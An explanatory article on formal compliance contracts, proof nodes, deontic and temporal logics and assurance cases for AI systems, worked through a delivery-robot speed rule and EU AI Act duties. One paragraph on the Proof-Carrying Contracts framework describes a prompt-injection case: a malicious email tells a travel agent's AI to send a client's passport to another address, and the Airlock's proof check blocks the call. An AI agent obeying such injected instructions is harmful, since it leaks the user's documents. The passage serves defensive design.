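# Formal compliance contracts and proof nodes for AI systems

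## The parts: rule, contract, proof and assurance case

Laws, technical standards and company policies set rules for AI systems, and developers and auditors need ways to show that a system obeys them. They usually rely on documents, test results and reviews. For some rules, they can add stronger evidence by using formal methods, the part of computer science that uses mathematics to reason about systems. With these methods, they can produce a proof that a program can check, showing that the system cannot break the rule as long as certain assumptions hold.

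A *compliance contract* puts a rule into a form that a proof can address. It pairs an assumption about a component's surroundings with a guarantee about the component that applies when the assumption holds. The guarantee expresses a requirement from a law, standard, policy or agreement. A *proof node* is the entry for a machine-checkable proof or verification result in an assurance case, the structured file of arguments and evidence that supports a claim about a system. Neither phrase appears to be an established term. The ideas behind them predate today's AI systems by decades, and the newer work combines them and applies them to software that nobody wrote line by line.

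### A robot with a speed rule

A hypothetical delivery robot illustrates the whole task. Its operator's policy forbids it to exceed 1.5 m/s while a person is within 2 m. A sensor measures the distance x, in metres, to the nearest person, and sets any reading below 0 to 0. A neural network turns x into a speed command, and a motor drive running conventional software follows it.

The network is the robot's *learned component*, the part whose behaviour comes from training. Neural networks have a reputation for being opaque, but mathematically a trained network is an ordinary function. It multiplies its inputs by stored numbers, the weights, adds the results, and applies a simple non-linear step, usually over many layers. Training chooses the weights. Once the developer freezes them, the same input always gives the same output. (Chatbots usually add a random draw at the end, but the network underneath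 is still a fixed function.)

The robot's network has one layer of three units and uses a very common non-linear step, r(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0:

f(x) = 0.4 + r(x) − r(x − 1) + 0.6·r(x − 2.5)

| Distance x (m) | r(x) | r(x − 1) | r(x − 2.5) | Speed command f(x) (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1.4 |
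| 5 | 5 | 4 | 2.5 | 2.9 |

The 2.9 m/s command at 5 m breaks no rule, because the policy sets no limit when the nearest person is more than 2 m away. Large language models are the same general kind of function, but they have billions of weights, so nobody can work out their behaviour on paper as a reader can here.

### From obligation to specification

The speed rule is an *obligation*, which is something that a law, standard or policy requires, whether or not anyone has written it formally. A *specification* is a statement in a formal language that a system or component either satisfies or does not. "For every x from 0 to 2, f(x) is at most 1.5" is a specification for the network. It is narrower than the obligation because it concerns a sensor reading and a command, not people and the robot's real speed. If the sensor misses a child crouching behind a crate, the network can satisfy the specification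 while the robot breaks the rule.

Regulators seldom write in formal languages. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking and online information, observes that the European Union's Digital Services Act and AI Act impose duties that act as specifications, although nobody drafted them as such, and that audit practice varies as a result. *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (2026) reviews the AI Act, the management standard ISO/IEC 42001 and the risk framework of the US standards institute NIST, among others, and finds that they describe what an organisation should assure, but none sets a standard for the evidence itself.

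Even short technical sentences can lose meaning when translated into a formal language. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026) uses language models to translate English statements about Java code into formal ones. One statement concerned inserting an item into a list at a valid position. A candidate translation required the position to be less than the list's length, which excludes insertion at the end. The paper's tool filters candidates by running tests and scoring how well each one matches the English. With a fairly small model, it raised the share of correct answers on one dataset from 75% to 91.6%. About one answer in twelve was still wrong, even though the sentences were much simpler than a statute.

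### Testing and proof

Testing runs a system on chosen inputs and compares the results with the specification. The robot's network passes tests at 0.5 m and 2 m, where it commands 0.9 and 1.4 m/s, but those results do not show what it does at 1.3 m. More tests narrow the gap. A computer could even test every input to a network this small, because a reading in the standard 32-bit number format has about 1.07 billion possible values from 0 to 2. A second input of the same kind would push the number of combinations above 10^18, and a camera image has many thousands of inputs. Conventional software has the same problem. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, notes that engineers cannot test every path through software of even moderate size.

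A proof gets around this by reasoning about cases in groups. For example, a proof that r(z) is never negative needs only two cases. If z is below 0, then r(z) is 0. Otherwise r(z) equals z, which is 0 or more. Every number falls into one of these cases, so together they prove the claim for infinitely many inputs.

"Every case" here means every case within a model. A proof about f treats arithmetic as exact and takes the reading x as given, so it leaves out rounding errors in the robot's chip and fog on its sensor. Testing is still useful alongside a proof because driving the real robot down a foggy street can expose both problems, even if no engineer thought to model them.

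*Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), a framework for using AI in safety-critical engineering, lists the conditions on which a guarantee depends and labels each by its kind of evidence: a mathematical proof, data with statistical uncertainty, a recorded decision by someone with the authority to make it, or an engineering assumption based on things like review and testing. Only a proof "discharges" a condition, while the others count as satisfied with stated evidence, so an auditor can tell which conditions were proved.

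### Proof checkers and the trusted base

A *verifier* is a program that tries to prove a specification or find a counterexample, meaning an input that violates it. A verifier is *sound* if it never reports a false property as proved. Many verifiers are large programs, and large programs have bugs, so a careful user wants more than the verifier's report that a property is proved. Some verifiers therefore produce a *certificate*, a record that a simpler program can check independently. If the record is a proof in a formal logic, the simpler program is a *proof checker*, which accepts the proof only if every step follows the rules of the logic. Checking a proof is usually easier than finding one.

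In the 1990s George Necula turned this division of labour into a security mechanism. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) used it to let the core of an operating system run programs from an untrusted source. Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) described the method in more detail. The consumer, the party that will run the code, publishes a safety policy listing the operations it allows and the conventions that foreign code must follow. The producer compiles the program and attaches a proof that it obeys the policy. The consumer's software uses the code and the policy to work out exactly what the proof must establish, then checks that it does. Once the proof passes, the code can run any number of times without further safety checks.

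The consumer, not the producer, has to derive the statement to be proved, since a producer could otherwise attach a valid proof of something irrelevant. Most tampering with the code or the proof makes the check fail, and if the check still succeeds, the altered code is safe too. A cryptographic signature offers less assurance because it identifies the author, and as Necula points out, trusted authors also make mistakes.

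His main worked example is a hand-optimised routine of fewer than twenty machine instructions that adds up the integers in a list. The policy requires the routine to read only permitted memory and return an integer, but it does not require the integer to be the correct total. A version that always returned 0 could also have a valid proof, because a proof shows only that the code meets its specification.

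The consumer still has to trust the implementation of the checker and the soundness of the safety policy. Both belong to the *trusted base*, which is everything that the proof does not establish but that must be correct for the proof to have its intended meaning. For the robot, the trusted base includes the proof checker, the translation of the speed rule into a formula, the match between f and the network that runs on the robot, and the sensor. Using a small, well-studied checker reduces the risk of error in the checker but not in the other parts.

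### Contracts between components

A proof about one part of a system nearly always assumes something about the other parts. Software engineers write such assumptions down as contracts. Meyer's 1992 paper *Applying "Design by Contract"* explains the idea with a courier in Paris. The client must hand over a parcel of at most 5 kg, with no side longer than 2 m, and pay 100 francs. The courier must deliver it within four hours. If the parcel is too heavy or the client has not paid, the courier does not have to deliver it.

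In a program, the client is the code that calls a routine, and the supplier is the routine itself. The *precondition* is what the caller must ensure before the call, and the *postcondition* is what the routine must ensure when it finishes. If the precondition is broken, the bug is in the caller. If the postcondition is broken, the bug is in the routine. Meyer built these conditions into his programming language, Eiffel, and credited earlier work by Robert Floyd, Tony Hoare and Edsger Dijkstra on proving programs correct. Later languages with contracts include the Java Modeling Language and Microsoft's Spec#. Liu and colleagues observe that programmers have nonetheless resisted writing contracts, mainly because they see them as a burden that delays release.

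The same pattern works for whole machines. A *contract* pairs an assumption about a component's surroundings with a guarantee about the component's behavior when the assumption holds. For the robot's motor drive, the assumption would be about the commands it receives, and the guarantee would be about the speed of the wheels. Engineers can then combine the contracts of several components by fixed rules, a kind of algebra, to derive a statement about the whole robot.

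Meyer also used contracts to argue against "defensive programming", the habit of having both sides check the same condition. He reasoned that redundant checks add code, and more code brings more errors. This argument is persuasive when a programmer can find and repair the side at fault, but weaker for a learned component, whose faults nobody can trace to a particular line. For learned components, the redundant check returns as a *guard*, conventional code that checks or limits the component's output before it takes effect.

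### Assurance cases

A proof about one formula is not enough to decide whether the robot may operate. An *assurance case* is a structured argument that a system meets a stated requirement, laid out as a graph of claims, reasoning steps and evidence. It has to explain why the evidence is enough, whereas older approaches to assurance specify the evidence and leave out the reasoning. For example, DO-178C, the guideline for software on commercial aircraft, describes 71 objectives for the most critical software, but Rushby notes that it gives no explicit rationale for why meeting them is enough.

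The practice grew out of industrial accidents, and Rushby traces much of it to Britain. The British nuclear industry began writing "safety cases" for its designs after the Windscale accident of 1957. In 1972 a government committee under Lord Robens argued that those who create risks should be responsible for controlling them, and that regulations should set goals instead of prescribing methods. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, an inquiry recommended safety cases for the offshore industry, and within a decade reportable accidents had fallen by more than 75%. That drop suggests safety cases helped, but the figure alone cannot separate their effect from that of other changes offshore.

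Safety cases got their present structure in the late 1970s, when British engineers were assessing a reactor design that relied on computers for its emergency shutdown. They had no good way to fit the computers into a narrative safety case, so they required an explicit argument from the evidence to the goals. These arguments were still hard to follow in long prose, and in the 1990s researchers at the University of York developed the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which draws them as diagrams. In GSN, a *goal* is a claim that needs justification, a *strategy* explains how the goal breaks down into smaller goals, and a *solution* is evidence that supports a goal directly (*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, 2026). *OntoGSN* (Momcilovic, Gallina and colleagues, 2025) adds that a solution is a pointer to an artefact, such as a test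 report, that is kept elsewhere. In these terms a proof node is a solution that points to a proof, so someone can change the proof file, or the network it concerns, without changing the diagram.

The early developers of structured safety cases knew that their arguments could not prove safety, because the evidence and the engineers' knowledge of the environment are always incomplete. Rushby calls such arguments inductive, meaning that the premises strongly support the conclusion but do not guarantee it. Proofs can still support parts of an assurance case. *Integration of Formal Proof into Unified Assurance Cases with Isabelle/SACM* (2020) placed machine-checked proofs inside a security case for Tokeneer, a benchmark design for a secure entry system. According to the same paper, no assurance case can be fully formal, since every proof relies on a model and people validate models by informal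 means.

### Joining the parts for AI

Several groups now combine these parts for AI systems. Momcilovic and colleagues demonstrate their GSN software on an assurance case about how well language models withstand adversarial attacks. *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* adapts OSCAL, a format for compliance records in cybersecurity, so that training a model generates evidence during the process. The paper tries the method on a credit-scoring model and a medical-imaging system.

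The framework in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) is the most direct descendant of Necula's work. It applies to AI agents, which are language models that act through tools such as payment or booking services. After two parties sign a formal contract, the agent must attach a proof to every tool call. A program named the Airlock derives the statement the proof must establish, checks the proof, and runs the call only if the check succeeds. In the paper's example, a travel agency's agent may commit at most 2,000 euros, may send a passport only to the consulate, and may book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. If a malicious email tells the agent to send the passport to another address, no valid proof exists, so the call does not run.

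The main attraction of this scheme is that nobody has to prove anything about the language model. The trusted base consists of the proof checker, the Airlock's software and the descriptions of what each tool does in the world. In the hotel clause, another AI model produces the ratings, and both parties agree in advance to treat them as true. The proof therefore establishes that the recorded rating is at least 7, but not that the hotel is good.

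The meanings of "contract" and "compliance" vary between papers. For Ciliberto and colleagues, a contract is an agreement that two parties sign. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) uses the word for a framework that limits how much an agent may consume and how long it may run. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, stays closer to Meyer and proposes formal specifications of behaviour for agents that otherwise work from prompts. In *Retractable Contracts* (2016), a work of programming theory, compliance is a relation between two contracts that holds when a client's requests and offers have all been met by the time the interaction can go no further. The nearest precedent for a compliance contract in the sense that fits the robot is *Solving Financial Regulatory Compliance Using Software Contracts* (2019), which proposes encoding financial regulations as software contracts so that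 a bank can check compliance continuously instead of just before a product's release.

For the robot, the work runs in this order:

1. Formalise the speed rule, which means settling what "person", "within 2 m" and "exceed" mean for this machine.
2. State the required behaviour over time, since people walk in and out of range during a trip.
3. Divide the obligation among the sensor, the network and the motor drive as contracts.
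4. State the property that the network's contract demands of f, and prove it for every reading that the assumption allows.
5. Check the *deployed network*, the network as it runs with its real arithmetic, software and hardware, against the function that the proof covers.
6. Protect whatever resists proof, for instance with a guard.
7. File the proof as a proof node in the robot's assurance case.
8. Judge how much the proof node supports, and which changes to the robot would put it out of date.

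## Turning a legal rule into a formal obligation

In ordinary logic, the robot's speed rule becomes "if x ≤ 2, then v ≤ 1.5", where v is the robot's speed in m/s. A verifier can work with that formula, but the formula doesn't represent the robot's duty to obey the rule. If the robot passes someone at 1.8 m/s, the formula is false, but the duty still exists and the robot has broken it. The formula also leaves out exceptions, which most rules have, and the new duties that a breach often creates. Suppose the operator's policy also allows higher speeds during authorised tests and requires the robot to stop within 1 second after any breach. Several formal languages can express these additions.

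### Obligation, permission and prohibition

*Deontic logic* extends ordinary logic with operators for norms. O(p) is an obligation to make p true, P(p) is a permission to do so, and F(p) is a prohibition on doing so. *Deontic Temporal Logic for Formal Verification of AI Ethics* (Priya T.V. and Rao, 2025) defines P(p) as ¬O(¬p) and F(p) as O(¬p), where ¬ means "not".

Logicians usually explain these formulas with ideal worlds, in which everyone does what they ought to do. O(p) is true if p holds in every ideal world, and P(p) is true if p holds in at least one. At least one ideal world must exist, but the real world need not be ideal, so O(p) can be true while p is false, as happens in a breach.

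Duties that follow a breach are harder to formalize. Let b stand for "the robot breaks the speed rule". The policy forbids b, so b is false in every ideal world, and any statement of the form "if b, then ..." is true there. If the operator writes the duty to stop as O(b → stop), the formula is true but useless, because O(b → accelerate) is also true.

Moving the operator, as in b → O(stop), solves the problem for the robot but not for every rule. A buyer who misses a payment date may have to pay late, with interest. Both O(pay on time) and O(pay late) then hold, but no world can satisfy both, and the logic requires an ideal world in which every obligation is met. Philosophers call a duty that arises from breaching another duty a *contrary-to-duty* obligation. Such obligations are a main reason why languages for contracts and statutes go beyond the basic operators.

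### Exceptions and priorities

A conclusion is *defeasible* if further information can overturn it. *Defeasible deontic logic* combines this idea with the deontic operators. Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025), in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, use it to encode part of an Australian consumer code for telephone companies. A rule has the form

r: a₁, ..., aₙ ⇒ c

where r is a label, the a's are premises and c is the conclusion, which may carry [O], [F] or [P]. Two rules from the consumer code, with a minus sign for "not", are:

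- complaint(X) ⇒ [O] −closeComplaint(X)
- complaint(X), consentConsumer(X) ⇒ [P] closeComplaint(X)

Suppose a company must keep a complaint open but may close it if the customer agrees. These rules conflict when the customer agrees, so whoever writes the rules also writes a *superiority relation*, a list of which rules override which. To derive a conclusion, the reasoning program finds a rule that supports it and then checks every rule that supports the opposite conclusion. The conclusion holds only if each opposing rule has an unmet premise or is overridden by a stronger rule that applies.

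*Formal Contract Logic* (FCL) uses the same rule form and adds types of obligation that differ in timing. In *Formal Contract Logic Based Patterns for Facilitating Compliance Checking against ISO 26262*, Castellanos Ardila and Gallina apply FCL to the safety standard for electronics in road vehicles. They write an exception as a permission with higher priority. For example, a manufacturer must carry out every phase of the safety process, but may omit a phase if it has tailored the process and given a rationale.

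| Type of obligation | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | It must hold at every instant while the duty is in force | Stay at or below 1.5 m/s near a person |
| Achievement | It must happen at least once | Stop after a breach |
| Preemptive | Doing it before the duty arises also counts | Pay a bill before it arrives |
| Non-preemptive | Only doing it after the duty arises counts | A stop made before the breach does not count |
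| Perdurant | The duty remains after someone violates it | A robot that misses the 1-second limit must still stop |

With these types, the robot's policy takes four rules:

- r1: personNear ⇒ [OM] slow
- r2: authorisedTest ⇒ [P] −slow
- r3: personNear, −slow ⇒ [OANPP] stop
- r4: authorisedTest ⇒ [P] −stop
- r2 > r1, r4 > r3

[OM] marks a maintenance obligation, and [OANPP] marks an achievement obligation that is non-preemptive and perdurant. If the robot drives at 1.8 m/s with someone 1 m away and no test is under way, r1 creates a duty, which the robot is violating, and r3 creates a duty to stop. During an authorised test, r2 and r4 override r1 and r3.

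Because r4 is a separate exception, a speeding robot has a duty to stop unless someone shows that a test is authorised. Dropping r4 and adding the premise −authorisedTest to r3 would be shorter but unsafe, because a rule applies only when the program can establish every premise. If the register of tests went offline, the program could establish neither authorisedTest nor its negation, so the new r3 would not apply and the robot would have no duty to stop.

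The four rules still lack the 1-second limit, since the FCL operators have no place for a number.

### Duties that follow a breach

Symboleo is a language for commercial contracts that does have deadlines. Parvizimosaed (2022), in *Symboleo*, gives every obligation a debtor, a creditor, a condition and a result that the debtor must bring about. An optional trigger before an arrow creates the obligation. In the thesis's sample contract for a sale of meat, the duty to pay late looks like this:

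`Olpay : violates(Opay.instance) → Obligation(buyer, seller, true, happens(paidLate, _))`

Opay is the original duty to pay by the due date. Symboleo's software tracks each obligation as a separate object that moves between states such as "in effect", "fulfilled" and "violated". Opay can therefore be "violated" while Olpay, the duty to pay late, is "in effect", so the two duties don't contradict each other.

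The language also has *powers*, which are rights to change someone's legal position. For instance, the seller may suspend delivery after a missed payment. The legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld distinguished eight legal concepts of this kind. Parvizimosaed keeps only obligation and power, arguing that software can monitor only those two.

Written in the same pattern, the robot's second duty becomes:

`Ostop : violates(Oslow.instance) → Obligation(operator, siteOwner, true, happensBefore(stopped, exceeded + 1 second))`

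Here Oslow is the duty to stay slow near people, and "exceeded" is the moment the robot breaks it. If Oslow has an exception for authorised tests, it is not in force during one and cannot be violated, so the formula needs no exception of its own. Symboleo also requires the operator to name who owes the duty and to whom, which the FCL version does not.

Olpay has no deadline, so if a buyer never pays, monitoring software can never report a second violation. The robot's deadline lets its monitor report one after exactly 1 second.

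LegalRuleML serves a different purpose. It is an XML format, so that different programs can exchange the same rules, and OASIS's *LegalRuleML Core Specification Version 1.0* (2021) made it an official standard of that industry body. It extends an older rule format with elements for overriding rules and for the period in which a norm is valid. A committee tutorial, Palmirani, Paschke and Athan (2015), in *LegalRuleML*, also lists elements for penalties and reparation. A draft that circulated at OASIS links a penalty to the rule it enforces, and for the robot such a link would look roughly like this:

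```
<lrml:Reparation>
  <lrml:appliesPenalty keyref="#stop"/>
  <lrml:toPrescriptiveStatement keyref="#slow"/>
</lrml:Reparation>
```

Catala, a programming language from the French research institute Inria, is for statutes that define a calculation, such as a tax or a housing benefit. Programmers write the code directly beneath the article of law it implements, so a lawyer can compare the two. Each quantity has a general definition and labelled exceptions. If two exceptions apply and neither has priority, the program stops with an error. Catala suits the robot's policy less well because Catala programs calculate results and do not track who has broken which duty.

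### Settling the words

None of these languages can tell the operator what "near" means. Someone has to decide, and the formula is only as good as the decision. For the robot, the operator might settle the terms like this:

| Term | Decision |
|---|---|
| Person | Any human, including a child, a wheelchair user and the robot's own attendant |
| Within 2 m | The shortest horizontal distance between the person and the robot's body is 2 m or less |
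| Exceed | The wheel speed is above 1.5 m/s at any instant, with no averaging |
| Authorised test | A signed record names the robot, the place and the hours |
| Stop | The wheel speed reaches 0 within 1 second of the first instant of the breach |

The decision on "exceed" means the robot can breach the rule in situations that no control software could prevent, which the policy's author may not have expected. If the robot's network commands 2.9 m/s when the nearest person is 5 m away, and someone else then steps out of a doorway 1 m ahead, the robot is in breach at once. The operator can accept this and rely on the duty to stop, or add a grace period for braking. The operator keeps the strict version because it is simpler and leaves the network's specification unchanged.

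### The wording of the EU AI Act

The AI Act poses the same problem on a larger scale. Its technical duties for high-risk systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness, mix terms a program can check with terms that need a human decision first.

| Provision | What a program can check | What someone must decide first |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 12 and 19, on logs | The system records events automatically, and the provider keeps the logs for at least six months | Which events are relevant, and whether the system's purpose makes a longer period "appropriate" |
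| Article 13, on transparency | Instructions for use accompany the system | Whether its operation is "sufficiently transparent" for users to interpret the output |
| Article 15, on accuracy and robustness | The instructions state the accuracy figures | Which level is "appropriate" |

In the notation of defeasible deontic logic, the duties on logs could read:

- highRisk(S), relevantEvent(S, E) ⇒ [O] logged(E)
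- logged(E), youngerThanSixMonths(E) ⇒ [F] delete(E)

A program can check the second rule from timestamps alone, but checking the first depends on what counts as a relevant event. For a chatbot, that might be each conversation, each answer or each document it retrieves.

*Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) dates the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026, but the EU has since postponed them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's July 2026 article *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The earlier date is for the uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and the later one is for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

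Existing tools mostly handle the easier part of the EU AI Act. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) finds that questions about a system's risk category are comparatively easy to express as rules. A checker can use a questionnaire to establish whether the system interacts with people or belongs to a listed area. Coverage is lower for duties that last throughout a system's life, where compliance depends on evidence rather than questionnaire answers.

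### From reviewed obligations to machine checks

Two projects from 2026 check such evidence automatically, and in both, people make the legal decisions beforehand.

In *Ontological Knowledge Blocks* (Sharma and Kunkel, 2026), a compliance engineer first writes and approves a short structured record of each obligation. A compiler then turns the record into a check in SHACL, a web standard for testing whether graph data has the required parts and values. The same record always produces the same check. With every decision, the AI system issues a small graph of evidence that links the decision to the model, the log entry and the explanation, and SHACL software runs the check on that graph.

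Their test case is an AI scheduler that divides computing time between research groups. One check compares the hours a and b that two groups receive, and reports a violation if

|a − b| / max(a, b) > t

where t is a declared fairness threshold. If one group gets 100 hours and the other 70, the ratio is 0.3, which fails a threshold of 0.2. Across 24 runs, the checks found the faults that the researchers had planted, at a median of roughly 15 to 62 milliseconds per run. A decision without an explanation passed the profiles for the US and China but failed the one for the EU.

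The runs show that the method works on a handful of hand-made cases, but they do not test whether its rules represent the law correctly. Sharma and Kunkel state that the method does not automate legal interpretation. They also warn that a check can fail silently if it looks for a type of record under the wrong name, because it then finds nothing to test and reports no violation.

Paul and Nandy go further with the Act's vague terms, replacing each one with a declared number. They turn Articles 8 to 15 into 43 pass-or-fail tests that run before and after each release of a system. For "appropriate" robustness, the threshold comes from the provider's documented baseline and a minimum based on the state of the art. For "possible biases" in a chatbot, the tests keep the request the same, change the demographic details of the person asking, and compare the answers on eight measurable features.

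One of their examples shows why repeated checks matter. A financial chatbot passes its assessment, and three weeks later the company rebuilds the collection of documents from which the chatbot retrieves facts. The share of answers with invented content rises from 4% to 9%. The model's weights have not changed, so the rebuild does not clearly count as the "substantial modification" that requires a new assessment under the Act. One of the 43 tests compares a digital fingerprint of the documents with the one from the last assessment, and forces a new assessment if they differ.

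On two company systems, the tests reproduced every finding of a manual expert audit, including three violations that could lead to penalties, and cut the audit work by roughly 75%. This is good evidence that the tests save labour, but weaker evidence that the thresholds are right. A court could reject a number that the auditors accepted and the software applied, although writing the number down at least gives the court a specific threshold to assess.

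In *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, Marino and Lane (2026) want to automate the repairs too. Their blueprint has an "Inspector" that diagnoses violations and a "Mechanic" that fixes them, for example by filtering a dataset or retraining a model, after which the Inspector runs again. They argue that AI systems change too quickly for human assessors, whose findings may be out of date by the time they finish. They consider a false finding of compliance worse than a false finding of violation, because it stops the Mechanic from making a necessary repair.

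The blueprint sets design goals and describes a benchmark, but it includes no working system. It also depends on a harder task than those in the two projects above. Sharma and Kunkel's compiler applies decisions that people have already made, whereas an Inspector must reach a verdict on the whole system, which includes interpreting any vague terms that nobody has settled. The case for speed is convincing for checks that apply settled decisions, but it does not show that a program can make the legal judgements.

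### When a formula misses its meaning

A formal check can also run without error and still test the wrong thing. Priya T.V. and Rao combine deontic logic with operators for time, such as "always" and "eventually", to assess COMPAS, a system that predicts whether defendants in US courts will reoffend. They write five ethical properties and test them with Z3, an automated theorem prover. COMPAS fails three, and they conclude it is unethical.

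The paper acknowledges that the test covers a dataset of past cases, not the model itself. The larger problem is how the formulas are mapped to that dataset. One property obliges the system to assess people without using sensitive attributes. It is written O(¬η → λ), where η means "the system considers sensitive attributes" and λ means "the system performs an assessment". In the data, however, η is true when the defendant is African-American, and λ is true when the `is_recid` column equals 1, meaning that the defendant reoffended. The formula therefore requires every defendant who is not African-American to have reoffended. COMPAS fails this requirement, but any system would, so the failure is not evidence about its fairness.

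COMPAS may well be unfair, but this result is not evidence either way. Even a sound logic and a sound prover cannot detect a wrong link between a symbol and what it is supposed to represent in the world.

### Formalisation by language models

Encoding law by hand is slow. Horner and colleagues cite informal reports that an experienced coder manages four or five pages a day. They tested whether language models could do the work, using OpenAI and DeepSeek models current in early 2025. One model split the consumer code into short passages, and others translated each passage into rules.

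The researchers then asked six questions about the output:

1. Do the rules cover the whole passage?
2. Is each rule valid in form?
3. Is its content correct?
4. Does it use the right operator?
5. Are its premises appropriate?
6. Are its terms clear and consistent?

A rule that fails one of questions 2 to 5 also fails the later ones. A rule's score is the share of questions 2 to 6 that it passes. The passage's score is the average over its rules, halved if the answer to question 1 is no. For example, if a passage yields one perfect rule and one that uses the wrong operator, the second passes only questions 2 and 3 and scores 0.4, so the average is 0.7. If the model also left out a rule, the passage's score is halved to 0.35.

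Horner and colleagues describe errors that would matter in practice. One early output turned a permission to close a complaint into an obligation to close it. Another listed every circumstance in which a company may close a complaint but omitted the basic duty to keep it open. Models also joined conditions with "and" where the code had "or". Better instructions removed some of these errors, including the confusion of "and" with "or". Overall, Horner and colleagues report "promising alignment" between the models' output and rules written by experts.

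A second way to test faithfulness is to translate the formula back into English. Liu and colleagues, whose tool formalises English statements about Java code, use a language model to describe each candidate formula. A model then checks whether the description covers every clause of the original and whether it adds anything. It scores the match from −1 to 1, and the tool discards candidates whose average over eight scores is below 0.6. Asking only whether the two texts were equivalent worked less well, because the models were too sensitive to differences in phrasing.

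| Statements | Model | First answer correct | Correct among answers the tool accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 generated from correct formulas | Claude Opus 4.8 | 90.6% | 92.6% |
| 96 generated from correct formulas | GPT-5.5 | 88.5% | 95.6% |
| 39 written by a researcher | GPT-oss | 74.4% | 86.8% |
| 66 incorrect or misleading on purpose | GPT-oss | 54.5% | 61.3% |

Even with the strongest models, 4% to 8% of accepted formulas were wrong. The last row is the most worrying for law. Liu and colleagues suggest that models tend to produce statements that look valid, so they struggle to translate a faulty one as it stands. A statute with a drafting error also needs a faithful translation, so that someone can notice the error. The tool also filters candidates by running the Java code, and a statute has no code to run. Error rates could therefore be higher for legal text.

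Translating a candidate back into English can also miss errors. In one example, a candidate received a perfect score because its English description matched the original, but running the code showed that it crashed when the inserted item was empty.

The tool's final step may suit legal work better. When two candidates remain, the software finds a concrete case in which they differ, and the user chooses the right outcome. If one candidate for the robot used x < 2 and another x ≤ 2, the user would decide whether 1.6 m/s is allowed when a person is exactly 2 m away. The policy's author can decide that without reading any logic.

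Human experts also make mistakes. The meat contract in Parvizimosaed's thesis obliges both sides to keep its contents confidential until six months after termination, but the formula appears to count the six months from activation. Someone other than the author needs to review a formula, even when an expert wrote it.

### Requirements that resist formalisation

Some requirements seem to have no faithful formula. *Abductive Vibe Coding (Extended Abstract)* (Murphy, Babikian and Chechik, 2026) gives the example of a program that flags bank accounts for possible money laundering. Its logic should follow "best practices", and the reasons it gives should not be speculative or accusatory. Any formula for "accusatory" would arguably replace the requirement with a different one.

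Paul and Nandy propose making the replacement openly, with a declared and justified number. This works best when people broadly agree on what to measure. It is riskier for a term like "bias", because a developer can improve all eight measured features while the chatbot still treats people unfairly in a way that isn't measured.

Murphy and colleagues leave the vague term undefined. Their method, which is still under development, uses an AI model to break the claim "this program is adequate" into smaller claims, some of which contain formally undefined terms such as Accusatory(s). Software checks whether the smaller claims imply the larger ones, and proves the smaller claims it can. The rest go to the engineer as a checklist. If every item on the list is true, the program meets its requirements.

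In the bank example, analysis of the code can prove that the program can give only seven different reasons. The engineer still has to judge whether any of them is accusatory, but seven sentences are few enough to check in full.

This answer to the objection keeps the original requirement, so it is better than a threshold in the cases where it works. But it requires the program to have a short list of possible outputs, which a chatbot lacks. A developer who wants the same assurance for a chatbot would have to restrict its answers, for instance to sentences a reviewer has already approved.

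## Stating required behaviour over time

The robot's speed rule applies at every moment of a trip, and its duty to stop links two moments up to 1 second apart. *Temporal logics* are formal languages for requirements like these. A formula describes a *run*, the sequence of states a system passes through, so a program can check a trip's log for compliance. The logics below have no built-in way to record who owes a duty or which rule overrides another, so the specifier has to settle both first.

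### Linear temporal logic

In 1977, Amir Pnueli proposed *linear temporal logic* (LTL) as a way to reason about programs. Its formulas combine propositions, which are true or false at each step of a run, with ordinary logical connectives and a few operators that refer to later steps.

| Formula | True at a step if | Example for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| next p | p holds at the following step | next stopped |
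| always p | p holds at that step and every later one | always (near → slow) |
| eventually p | p holds at that step or some later one | eventually stopped |
| p until q | q holds at that step or some later one, and p holds at every step before then | slow until clear |

Many papers write □ or G for "always" and ◇ or F for "eventually". (This F is unrelated to the F for prohibition in deontic logic.)

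The order of the operators changes the requirement. "always (breach → eventually stopped)" requires the robot to stop after every breach, whereas "eventually (always stopped)" requires it to stop at some point and never move again.

LTL formulas describe infinite runs, but logs are finite. A program that reads a log therefore needs three verdicts: satisfied, violated and undecided so far. A log can show that the robot has violated "always (near → slow)", but not that it will always comply. No log can show that "always (breach → eventually stopped)" is satisfied or violated, because the robot could still stop later and another breach could still follow. The duty to pay late in the meat contract has the same defect.

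A deadline makes violations detectable, but LTL can express a deadline only by counting steps. If the log has ten steps per second, "within 1 second" becomes "now or in one of the next ten steps", and the formula is wrong if the logging rate changes.

### Signal temporal logic

*Signal temporal logic* (STL), which Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic set out in 2004, adds measured quantities and real time to temporal logic. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for automated driving, gives the standard definitions. The formula "eventually[a,b] p" is true at time t if p is true at some moment from t + a to t + b, and "always[a,b] p" is true if p holds throughout that interval.

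Let d be the recorded distance in metres to the nearest person, and v the recorded wheel speed in m/s. The robot's two duties become:

1. always (d ≤ 2 → v ≤ 1.5)
2. always ((d ≤ 2 and v > 1.5) → eventually[0,1] v = 0)

To allow for authorised tests, the operator adds "and not test" to the condition in each formula and sets "test" to true only when the register confirms that a test is authorised. If the register goes offline, "test" is false and both duties stay in force.

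STL can also measure how strongly a run satisfies or violates a formula. This score is called *robustness*, written ρ, and a program builds it up from the parts of the formula:

- ρ(d ≤ 2) = 2 − d, and ρ(v ≤ 1.5) = 1.5 − v
- ρ(not p) = −ρ(p)
- ρ(p and q) = min(ρ(p), ρ(q)), and ρ(p or q) = max(ρ(p), ρ(q))
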